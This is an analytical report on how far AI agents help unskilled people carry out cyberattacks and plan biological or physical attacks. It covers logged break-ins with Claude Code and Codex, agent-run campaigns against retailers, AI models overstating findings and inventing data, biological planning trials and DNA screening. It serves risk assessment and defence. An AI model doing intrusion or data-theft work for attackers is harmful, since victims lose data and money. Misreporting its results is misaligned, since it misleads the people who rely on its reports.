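Findings about AI models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models. They judged that by September 2026, 44% had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% had weakened considerably. The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, such as inventing references. Bad advice about DNA is the same kind of failure. A person's difficulty in handling cells is a human limitation, and Queen and Zou tested no people, so their results give little indication of how long that part of the trial's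 findings will hold.

The trials tested advice rather than delegation. Active Site's participants sent the models an average of about 23 prompts a day. An agent could now do much of the planning by running the design software, comparing the result with the goal, and giving the user a list of what to use. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems, released since their trial, that make far fewer errors in such analysis. A novice might therefore no longer have to do the step at which 31 people went wrong. Nobody has yet published a trial of comparable size in which novices delegate the computer work and do only the bench work. Such a trial would be a better guide to current agents than a repeat of the old design.

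In other respects the laboratory tasks were easier than a real project. The participants didn't have to find a place to work, buy equipment or obtain ingredients. They did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project, and the organisers had simplified some of them, particularly the DNA assembly. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the successful participants could have set up a laboratory or finished a real project by themselves.

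But the conditions were also harsher in some ways. The participants had about 150 hours each, could not study at home, and could not ask anyone for help. Most were students earning an hourly wage, whereas someone with a strong motive might spend a year on the same tasks. Jia's estimates suggest that a year makes a big difference to the middle rows of the table. The easier and harsher conditions bias the results in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell from the trial which bias is larger.

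More trials would help to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers run before each release, but they take time to set up. The first one occupied a team of four for over a year and cost $1.9 million. The co-author writing for METR thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study, and proposes about two trials a year, each testing several models. The Active Site trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, a novice doing laboratory work. Trials with teams of experts trying to design something new would be much harder to arrange, so the co-author wants researchers to start piloting them now.

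The proposal for two trials a year depends on the developer being able to respond to a bad result. If a trial finds that a model on sale gives novices too much help, the company can tighten its safeguards after a few months of somewhat higher risk. As the co-author points out, this doesn't work for a release that can't be reversed. By the time a trial of a downloadable model had finished, people would have had copies for months, and the developer could use the result only in its decision about the next model.

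## Break-ins by people with little skill

Nobody can run a laboratory trial of break-ins at real companies and count everyone who tried and failed, so the evidence on unskilled hackers comes mostly from the traces they leave. Those traces have become much more detailed because coding agents keep records of their sessions on the machine where they run. An investigator who finds the records can read what the hacker asked for and what the agent did.

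### Vague instructions and fourteen breaches

In the first half of 2026, a man broke into a server and used it to attack other systems. The server's owner noticed, copied the intruder's working files before cleaning the machine, and gave the copies to security researchers. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

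The man did little of the technical work himself. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often gave Claude only vague instructions and left it to work out the details. Claude looked for exposed systems, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected the data. He apparently didn't pay for Claude Code, since his copy had belonged to a software developer and his folders held other stolen copies.

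A break-in gives an agent immediate feedback, which makes up for the user's ignorance. This helps explain how the man managed fourteen breaches even though novices do badly in ordinary coding sessions once something goes wrong. He also seems not to have needed to get into any particular company, so he could fail many times and still succeed.

He also managed this with older models, which OALABS identifies as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Both were at least a generation behind the frontier when OALABS published its findings in June.

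### Mistakes that don't stop the attack

The man had poor operational security, meaning he took very little care to avoid being identified or exposing his activity. He left his agents and their logs on a server that belonged to someone else, who could copy everything as soon as they noticed him. He also used Claude for private business, including a document with his full name, and later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers found no sign in the logs that he had made any money.

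These mistakes harm the attacker without affecting the break-in, so nothing prompts a novice to look for them. An attacker who leaves a name in a log may learn of it only when somebody publishes the log or the police arrive. The agent may be able to point out the problem, but an attacker who gives it vague technical goals hasn't asked it to.

Delegation also creates evidence that older methods didn't. An attacker who delegates to an agent leaves a written record of what they wanted, in their own words, whereas a ready-made hacking program leaves traces of what it did. The company that runs the model often has a copy of this record. Using a stolen account puts someone else's name on the company's copy, and using a downloaded model avoids creating one, but in either case the record on the attacker's own machine can remain.

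Sometimes the agent itself makes a mistake that exposes its operator. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an agent that accidentally started a file server in its own home directory. This let researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, read the operator's files, including the configuration and the instructions.

Attackers' poor operational security protects victims less than these stories might suggest. The OALABS logs show that the developer's machine was broken into in February 2026, about four months before the findings came out. The companies had lost their data by the time of publication, whether or not anyone could identify the intruder. Carelessness may shorten an attacker's career, and the risk of being caught may deter some people. Carelessness matters most in crimes that require the attacker to stay hidden for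 a long time. It hardly hinders someone who wants to do damage once and doesn't mind being identified afterwards.

### What attackers' logs show about skill

The OALABS case involves one man, while Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026) draws on a larger collection of logs from people using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Researchers at Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, found the logs after attackers accidentally exposed them online, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

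Talos concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they achieve with AI. Unskilled people could produce malicious programs that worked, though not well, and could do little to improve them. Skilled people built systems that surprised the researchers, including one that could complete an operation without a human.

One of the less skilled operators wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. This person seemed to understand little about programming and had the agent do all the development. The agent delivered a basic working tool, but then machines failed to connect properly and the program was too large for the server. The operator could not fix either problem alone. In both this collection and the OALABS logs, the models refused some requests, which slowed attackers more often than it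 stopped them. But this operator needed the agent's cooperation for every repair, so even an occasional delay was a serious obstacle.

A bulk mailer did somewhat better. He was building a platform to find out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked, and he often told the agent only what result he wanted. Talos rates him as intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but novice to intermediate at writing software. He got a large platform that ran but kept breaking. Its messages failed a standard sender authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began to limit them. The agent spent a substantial share of the sessions repairing faults that its own earlier changes had introduced.

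His knowledge of email helped him notice those faults. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages had been delivered, he knew the figure was implausible because some old addresses always fail. Someone new to bulk mail might have been pleased with it. He still couldn't say which part of the code was wrong, and at one point he asked the agent to reconstruct who had changed what and when. In the Python experiment with planted errors, a few people also noticed a defect but failed to fix it.

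| Attacker in Talos' study | Talos' view of their skill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a denial-of-service tool | Little understanding of programming | A basic tool that the operator couldn't maintain alone |
| Bulk mailer | Strong on email, weak to middling at software | A large platform with persistent faults |
| Collector of passwords and source code | Middling at running intrusions, weak to middling at software | Data from 54 systems, out of a list of 9,180 |
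| Security tester, possibly with permission for some of the work | Junior to middling in security, weaker at software | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attempt, none correct |

None of these people was a strong programmer, and the two who achieved the most understood the activity they were attempting. This fits Anthropic's finding that, in ordinary coding, understanding the problem mattered far more than having a job in software. For an attacker, that may mean knowing how email providers treat suspicious senders or how to organise a long list of targets. Someone without this knowledge can still ask an agent for a program but may not know what to do with it. Axios similarly sums up the finding about novices as difficulty in getting beyond the tools.

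The OALABS man is hard to fit into this pattern, since he got well beyond the tools. Another person in the Talos logs, who wanted to earn rewards from companies that pay for reports of security flaws, gave the agent instructions about as vague as the OALABS man's, asking it to find serious flaws of every kind and to be creative. The results were disappointing, and Talos expects such reports to be of little value to the companies. The OALABS man may have done better because an intruder only has to get in, while a company that pays for a report will check it and may ask questions that the sender can't answer.

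Talos' conclusion is also a judgement by analysts, and Talos gives no count of how many skilled and unskilled attackers succeeded. The researchers chose cases to illustrate the range of what they had found. They also inferred the attackers' skill from the same logs that showed the results, a problem that Anthropic's coding study shares.

### Anthropic's risk scores

A statistical study of misuse seems at first to contradict Talos. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

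- up to 35 points for the threat from the person, including their intent, their technical skill and their efforts to avoid detection
- up to 35 points for how far the model could contribute to the harm, with more points for agents and other automated access
- up to 30 points for actual or potential consequences

Guru and colleagues tested how much skill mattered by removing it from the score and comparing it with what was left. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). They conclude that technical skill is a weak guide to how much help an attacker gets from AI.

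But the score measures how much a model enabled someone to do, including harm that might have followed, not whether the attack worked. If a novice and an expert both ask an agent to search a company's internal network and only the expert succeeds, their scores could be fairly close, while Talos would describe two very different outcomes. Both findings can be true if unskilled people now attempt much the same things as skilled ones but succeed less often.

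The skill ratings are also uncertain. A Claude model graded each person's skill from their prompts and the tools they used. When someone delegates the work, the agent chooses many of those tools, so the model might overrate a novice who has a capable agent. Such errors would tend to weaken any correlation. Guru and colleagues add that removing skill from the score barely changes the ranking of the accounts. That is less informative than it sounds, because skill is only one of several factors in a part of the score worth 35 points.

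The change over time may matter more for novices. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers also saw more people of low and moderate skill using models during live operations as well as to prepare for them. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Live operations were still unusual. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network, whereas 69% used it to develop tools and other capabilities.

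### Which attackers researchers can see

Researchers have these logs only because each attacker was careless at least once, so the logs aren't evidence that novices are usually careless. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people attack companies with the help of agents, and 20 of them leave their logs exposed. Researchers will find only those 20 careless attackers, whatever the other 980 are like. The 980 might include people who breached far more than 14 companies, or hundreds who gave up after an afternoon.

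Established attackers lose their logs too. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* describes six weeks of session logs from an operator who worked inside ten organisations in April and May 2026. This was an established ransomware operation, the kind that locks victims' files until they pay. Exposed logs are therefore weak evidence that an attacker lacks skill. They may instead mean the attacker was working quickly on many machines, which agents encourage.

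This problem affects Talos' comparison of skilled and unskilled attackers less, because everyone in the study had made the mistake of losing control of their logs. The comparison could still mislead if skilled attackers who make that mistake are not typical of skilled attackers.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, warn that security companies have clear incentives to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon. The distortion probably lies more in the choice of cases than in the facts of each one, because a firm that recovers ten dull logs and one dramatic one will write about the dramatic one. Talos sells protection and had little to gain from reporting that novices get poor results, so that finding is somewhat more credible.

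Hughes and colleagues avoided both problems by reading open cybercrime forums. They first collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, and later extended the collection to July 2026. Two researchers read a sample of several thousand. Up to the end of 2025, they found little sign that AI was helping beginners overcome their lack of skill. Coding with Claude spread quickly on the forums from January 2026, but beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people increasingly complained about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain.

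Low-skilled criminals have long used programs written by others, which circulate on the forums cheaply or free. In the forum study, many found these more useful than code they had generated with AI. Uplift has to be measured against what beginners could already do with such programs, so a novice's break-in with an agent is not by itself evidence of uplift. In the OALABS case, the agent chose its approach for each target and wrote new code where needed, which goes beyond running a ready-made program. But nobody knows how many of the 14 companies the man could have breached without the agent.

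Studies of forums also miss closed groups and people who work alone, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. The OALABS man might never have appeared in such a study. Hughes and colleagues reply that if beginners were making large gains, a trade in guides and services would have grown up around them, as it did with earlier tools. That argument is reasonable for methods that people need to teach each other, but weaker for an agent that anyone can instruct in ordinary language, because there is less to sell.

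Records from victims provide a further check because they don't depend on attackers losing files or talking. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviewed cases from the year to June 2026 among customers whose systems the security company monitors. Staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI. Analysts confirmed 34 of these and added four more. In 35 of the 38 cases, criminals abused AI products or brands, mostly by offering fake AI software that infected the victim's computer. In the other three, attackers seemed to have used AI themselves, with a person in charge each time. Sophos confirmed no case in which an agent ran the attack.

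This count may be too low. Victims don't see the attacker's conversation with the agent, and an intrusion by an agent can look like one by a person, in which case staff would have had no reason to tag it. Still, if agents had run a large share of attacks on these customers, a year of cases would probably have included at least one clear example.

Attackers can also miss faults in their own tools. In one of the three cases, the ransomware locked the victim's files, which is what a quick test would check, but it also encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand for payment. Sophos thinks AI may have written the program, though the evidence is circumstantial.

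### Weak and well-defended systems

A count of breaches also depends on who was attacked. The clearest evidence comes from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Over about five weeks in January and February 2026, a person or small group gained access to more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. AWS rates their underlying skill as low to medium. They got in through login pages that were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second check of identity, and exploited no flaw in the devices themselves.

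At several organisations, the attackers got beyond the devices and obtained complete databases of login credentials. AWS says an operation of this size would previously have taken a much larger and more skilled team.

The attackers mostly failed against harder targets and usually moved on to easier ones. Their notes record systems that the owners had already repaired, connections that were closed and methods that didn't suit the target. They also noted that one confirmed victim's most important systems were well protected. AI gave them technically accurate instructions, but they struggled when conditions differed from the plan, and they couldn't debug a failed attempt or devise another approach.

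The attackers faced two obstacles. First, they couldn't adapt a plan or find out why it had failed, which an agent can increasingly do by itself. They seem to have used AI largely for plans and programs that they then ran, whereas the OALABS man let the agent act and react. His results suggest that delegating to models of about the same age already removed some of this difficulty. The second obstacle was that many systems had no weakness the attackers knew how to use. Retrying doesn't help with that, because an agent would have to find a flaw the defenders had missed, which takes a more capable model.

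Ordinary precautions also stopped the agent in the Unit 42 case. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains that two autonomous attempts failed because the targets required a login. Unit 42 still said the attempts failed narrowly, because targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable.

Even a low success rate can leave many victims when many systems are exposed. The password collector in Talos' study got data from 54 of 9,180 listed systems, or about one in 170. That is a low risk for any single organisation on the list, but the attacker had no particular interest in which ones the data came from. An attacker set on one well-defended organisation would need a method that works there, and none of these cases shows a novice with an agent breaking into such a target.

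The evidence is also older than the models now on sale. The AWS campaign ended in February 2026, Anthropic's data in March, and the forum and Sophos data mid-year. Sophos cautions that criminals' use of AI lags behind what the models can do, and that even a few months is a long time in this field.

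## Planning, choosing targets and profiting from an attack

Attackers usually break into a computer for some further purpose, such as making money, stealing secrets or causing damage. Even if an agent does all the technical work, somebody still has to decide what to attack, in what order to proceed, and how to use the access to achieve that purpose. A novice can try to delegate these decisions to the agent too. Several published cases show who made the decisions, because investigators recovered the attackers' instructions or the AI company had a copy.

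### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

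Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the target organisations and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

Those decisions took the operators little time. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract and sort a database, and a person took 5 to 20 minutes to approve what to keep. But quick decisions may still require skill, since someone may need only ten minutes to pick out the useful files because they have spent years learning what an intelligence service wants.

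Claude also sorted the stolen data by likely intelligence value, so the operators were approving a selection it had already made. The group then seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations. A lone novice would not have colleagues ready to exploit a successful break-in.

The operators also had to check the agent's claims. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or by presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Operators can check a password by trying it, but they need some knowledge of the subject to recognise that a supposed secret is already public.

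That obstacle may have shrunk since. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign from a year later, which Sela investigated for the security company Gambit. He accepted some of the agents' unverified claims about what they had breached because the many claims he could check against other evidence had proved accurate, but he warns that a few of the rest may be wrong.

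### Less human direction in 2026

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to breach nine Mexican government agencies. They took 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records, among other data, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers breached ten agencies and a financial institution, starting with the tax authority.

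People directed this campaign throughout, sending the models more than 1,000 prompts that led to more than 5,000 commands. But they relied partly on the models to decide what to do next. They had GPT-4.1 produce 2,597 reports on data from 305 internal servers, then gave the reports to Claude to learn from.

Claude proposed at least one target by itself. The attackers had got into the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes how Claude identified a server there as a gateway to the utility's industrial systems. Nobody had told Claude anything about such systems. The login attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the control systems, according to VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*.

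A novice might well have overlooked that server, so an agent can supply some of the knowledge needed to choose a target. But recognising an important system is easier than knowing whether attacking it would serve the attackers' purpose. These attackers were collecting citizens' records and had no obvious use for a water utility's controls.

By September 2026, some operators were giving much less direction. In the campaign that Sela investigated, one operator ran AI agents against hundreds of online retailers. The operator launched 105 attacks in six days, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. The operator typed only a few prompts per target, usually to start an attack, suggest a general next step or say what to do after getting in. In one prompt, the operator asked whether a report on a target's weaknesses contained anything worth pursuing, which left the agent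 to judge whether the target was worth attacking.

The hacker who set agents on more than 1,200 websites that autumn gave even shorter instructions. According to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, they sketched the hacker's preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The targets were online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours, and the agents chose their own route. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and eventually reported getting in through one. By contrast, the attackers in the AWS case at the start of the year had struggled to devise another approach when a plan failed.

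In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the discovery of an exposed server with an AI system that found flaws in popular web software, wrote attacks and launched them unattended, and said that attackers had crossed a significant threshold. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google believes no human was in the loop at any stage. The server also held data stolen from victims, so this was more than a laboratory exercise, although a comment in one of its files called it a pilot.

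A person had nonetheless set the system up and decided what it was for. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, adds that data about the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Neither account explains whether the operator had chosen those sites or the system had found them vulnerable. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's analysts see the overall threat as one in which AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

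| Case | What to attack | What to do next | What to do with the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | People chose about 30 organisations | Mostly the agent, with people approving each major stage | People chose the data and passed access to other teams |
| Mexican agencies, winter 2025–26 | Apparently people, though the agent singled out at least one system | People and agents together | People took records in bulk, for an uncertain purpose |
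| Online retailers, September 2026 | The operator, with some advice from the agent | Mostly the agents | The operator gave brief instructions |
| More than 1,200 websites, autumn 2026 | The hacker chose the kind of site | The agents | Unknown |
| French websites, reported in November 2026 | Unclear, but the operator seemed interested in certain sectors | The AI system | It took data, for an unknown purpose |

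Human direction fell over the year, probably partly because models improved. But the targets also changed. The espionage group wanted particular organisations, while the later operators could accept any they managed to break into, which requires much less direction. The cases therefore can't show how much human planning a current agent would need for an espionage campaign like the one in 2025.

### What the operators knew how to do

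The espionage group built its own system for directing many copies of Claude. The system relied mostly on existing security tools, and Anthropic notes that the custom work was connecting them. That still takes skill, and the group also had the staff to run several intrusions at once.

Accounts of the Mexican case differ on who was behind it. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) describes one attacker who combined manual techniques with AI, whereas Live Science describes a small group. Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence helped amateur hackers break into government servers in Mexico* calls the attackers amateurs. That label is doubtful because a complete novice would not have known any manual techniques to use.

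The retail operator corrected details of the agents' web code and asked them to remove traces of the break-ins, so this person knew something about websites and investigations. Less is known about the hacker with the 1,200 targets. Fagerland, the researcher who found the operation, was impressed by some of the techniques, but those were the agents' work. The hacker's instructions named preferred tactics, which suggests some familiarity with break-ins. The software for running the agents was free and open.

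Whoever built the system that Google found connected several AI models into one working process. A novice might now be able to do that with a coding agent's help, but no public account shows that a novice built this system.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reviews cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each sustained campaigns against many victims. It argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It also notes that free software now reproduces much of the system that the espionage group had to build.

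That free software matters a good deal for novices, because they don't need the skill to build an attack system once somebody has published one. The rest of the evidence is too weak to fully support the conclusion. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had seen. One person doing the work of a team also shows that agents save labour, but not that the person lacked skill. An experienced criminal who no longer needs four colleagues is a serious problem for defenders, but is little evidence of what a beginner could do.

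Published attack tools don't always work. After software makers repaired two widely shared flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed methods for exploiting them appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. A beginner would have had trouble telling which ones worked, though an agent could test them.

### Any weak system or one in particular

An opportunistic attacker will accept any victim, so they can attack everything in a broad category and keep access to whatever they break into. The victims are then mostly determined by which attacks succeed. The hacker with the 1,200 websites could ignore the failures because each attempt cost only a few dollars. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that costs this low fundamentally change "the economics of exploitation".

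This also explains why modest technical methods are enough. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said that the automated attacks in its report used no groundbreaking techniques and exploited problems that owners had left unfixed. Some owners will always be slow to fix such problems, and an attacker with no preference among victims can succeed by attacking only them.

An attacker targeting a particular organisation can't pick the easiest of 1,200. If the organisation's main systems have no obvious weakness, the attacker has to find another way in, judge how much they can do before staff notice, and decide when the result is good enough to stop.

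A Russian espionage operation described in Anthropic's 2026 review shows how much judgement choosing targets can take. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. To reach some individuals, they broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Someone had to know which people were worth following, that they stayed in hotels, and that a hotel supplier might be easier to break into than a ministry. AI did much of the work at every stage, and people stepped in mainly to refine its workflows.

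Attackers use AI to help choose targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report described attackers asking models to map the departments and outside suppliers of large companies, especially around finance and security. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September that a group linked to China had used language models to profile high-value targets. A novice could ask a model for the same research.

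Google's analysts argued in May that such help lets attackers concentrate their people on the "higher-order strategic elements" of a campaign. This benefits a group that already has capable strategists, but a beginner without them would have to rely on the agent for the strategy as well as the research. An agent's strategy is harder to evaluate than its ability to break into a website, because the agent may carry out a bad plan perfectly and get no error message showing that the target was a poor choice.

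### Noisy attacks

Automated attacks also tend to leave a lot of evidence for defenders to notice. Markovic reports that Google's analysts found that current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. At the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and banned the accounts.

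Noisy agents are most useful against the victims least likely to notice them, such as the many small websites that nobody monitors. An opportunist also loses little if one owner does notice and block the agents, because hundreds of other sites remain. An attacker with one target may lose the only way in, and the staff will then be looking for the next attempt.

Even a noisy attack can do damage before anyone stops it. In October 2026 the founder of OpenCode, a coding platform, complained publicly that an AI model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours straight. The attackers still got into some accounts, affecting 1.4% of users, Forlini reports.

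Google expects automated attacks to become stealthier as models and tools improve, and skilled groups are already working on this. The Russian operators in Anthropic's review used agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it. This removes one source of exposure, but the operators had to know that detection was a problem and set up a process to deal with it. A novice could get the same protection without that knowledge if somebody built the process into a free tool.

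### Turning access into money or damage

Counts of breached companies can exaggerate what attackers gained. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker with the 1,200 targets had taken. The home appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the breached site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a website run by an outside vendor. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, but a support site is probably worth very little to a thief.

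Other campaigns show a similar gap between access and gain. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports that an attacker called CyberXero used Claude Code to reach the administration pages of 429 websites but took records from only four organisations. In the retail campaign, Sela traced at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards to two companies and found that the operator had installed card-stealing code on the websites of five. These are minimum figures, since investigators may have missed other thefts.

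An attack can still be profitable if only a few of its victims are valuable. Sela estimates that the retail operator spent between $12,000 and $18,000 on AI models over seven weeks, and 600,000 stolen cards could be worth far more to someone able to use or sell them. The attacker didn't need to know in advance which two companies the cards would come from.

The attacker still needed a way to profit. In Anthropic's 2026 review, the people who came closest to running a complete criminal business were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Some took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. One ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies he was also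 extorting.

Agents did nearly all the work in one of the group's larger thefts, which reached the data of about 200 organisations through a single software supplier. The extortion was an established practice long before agents were involved. A newcomer would have to win buyers' trust or negotiate with a victim's lawyers, and neither depends much on computer skills. The man in the OALABS logs got into 14 companies, but there is no sign that he earned anything.

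Profiting is simpler when attackers can use their access to spend or take money directly. The people who broke into OpenCode's user accounts ran up charges on them, and some users lost as much as $1,700. Another hacker Fagerland observed tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange, though Reuters does not report that this succeeded. Targets that hold money directly tend to know that attackers want it, and many defend themselves accordingly.

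The purpose of the Mexican thefts remains uncertain. Live Science quotes a Gambit blog post in which Curtis Simpson, the company's chief strategy officer, suggested that the attackers may have wanted to create fraudulent identities. He added that they had enough access to delete all the data and make the systems unrecoverable.

Causing damage requires less planning than profiting from an attack. A vandal doesn't need to find a buyer, understand the stolen files or stay unnoticed afterwards. Damage can even be unplanned, as in the retail campaign, where an agent destroyed a victim's data while cleaning up after itself. The difficulty of making money may therefore discourage thieves but give little protection against people who want to cause harm or are careless about it.

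### Planning a physical attack

Researchers have studied the planning of physical attacks by asking people to write plans and having experts grade them, because they don't have logs of large numbers of attempts to read. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, reports the best-known exercise. Teams of three played malicious actors planning a biological attack in a fictional scenario. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then rated the plans' biological and operational feasibility.

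The teams with AI did not produce significantly better plans, and the experts found serious problems in every plan. Mouton and colleagues also observed that the models mostly repeated information already available online. The exercise involved few teams, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It tested chatbots from 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

Later work has been less reassuring. Brent and McKelvey, also writing for RAND, concluded in 2025 that models could already guide motivated users. That year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 described a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Sonnet 4 without its usual safeguards averaged 42%, and those who had Opus 4, also without safeguards, averaged 63%. Anthropic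 could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed stricter protections, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

The two trials are not directly comparable, because RAND's experts judged a whole operation while Anthropic's graders scored a plan for acquisition. Still, a language model made no measurable difference in 2023 and one raised scores about two and a half times in 2025, which is hard to explain unless the models' advice had improved. Both trials predate current agents, which can research and revise a plan over many hours instead of answering one question at a time.

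A higher score means experts found more of what they were looking for in a document. It doesn't show that the author could carry out the plan or would recognise when to change it. Unlike a failed login, a document also gives no immediate sign that something is wrong, so if the agent has overstated what it knows, as Claude did in the espionage campaign, a novice may not find out until they try to act on the plan.

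## Getting physical materials and laboratory work done

Carrying out a written plan for a physical project takes materials, equipment, a room and someone to do the manual work. An AI agent produces only information, which is enough to create a computer program but not to do physical work. An agent can order glassware, but a company has to pack it and a carrier has to deliver it. The agent depends on other people at each step, and any of them can refuse, ask questions or tell the authorities.

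Suppose the club with the website also wants a small laboratory for testing pond water.

| What the club needs | What an agent can do | Who can refuse or report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and test kits | Compare products and fill in the order | The supplier and the carrier |
| A microscope | Find one at a good price and write to the seller | The seller |
| A room with a sink | Search listings and draft the application | The landlord, and later the neighbours |
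| The tests themselves | Write instructions and interpret photographs | The member who does the work |

Nobody on this list has a reason to object to pond water, but the same people could notice if the project were dangerous. A better model might shorten the shopping list or improve the letter to the landlord, but the landlord would still decide whether to agree.

Failure is also riskier than it is on a computer. An agent that fails to log in to one website can try the next for a few dollars, whereas a supplier who turns down a suspicious order may report it. Suppose a project needs ten purchases and each has an independent 20% chance of prompting a report. The buyer would get through all ten unreported only about 11% of the time. The 20% is invented, and most ordinary purchases prompt no report. But the risk compounds in the same way as an agent's errors, so each further attempt makes a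 report more likely.

The Active Site trial can't show how strong this barrier is, because its participants worked in a laboratory that somebody else had stocked.

### Screening DNA orders in the United States

Companies make synthetic DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks the customer and compares the sequence with ones linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.

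Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace it to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could also do harm. Private organisations acted first, and by the mid-2000s they had written screening software for DNA companies. Epstein and colleagues describe what followed as a series of reactions by government and industry.

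Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services is still advisory. It recommends that suppliers and customers verify anyone who receives a sequence of concern and keep records of each transfer, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency. In April 2024 a White House framework made screening a condition of federal money. Researchers with government life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that met the framework's requirements, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order of May 2025 then directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

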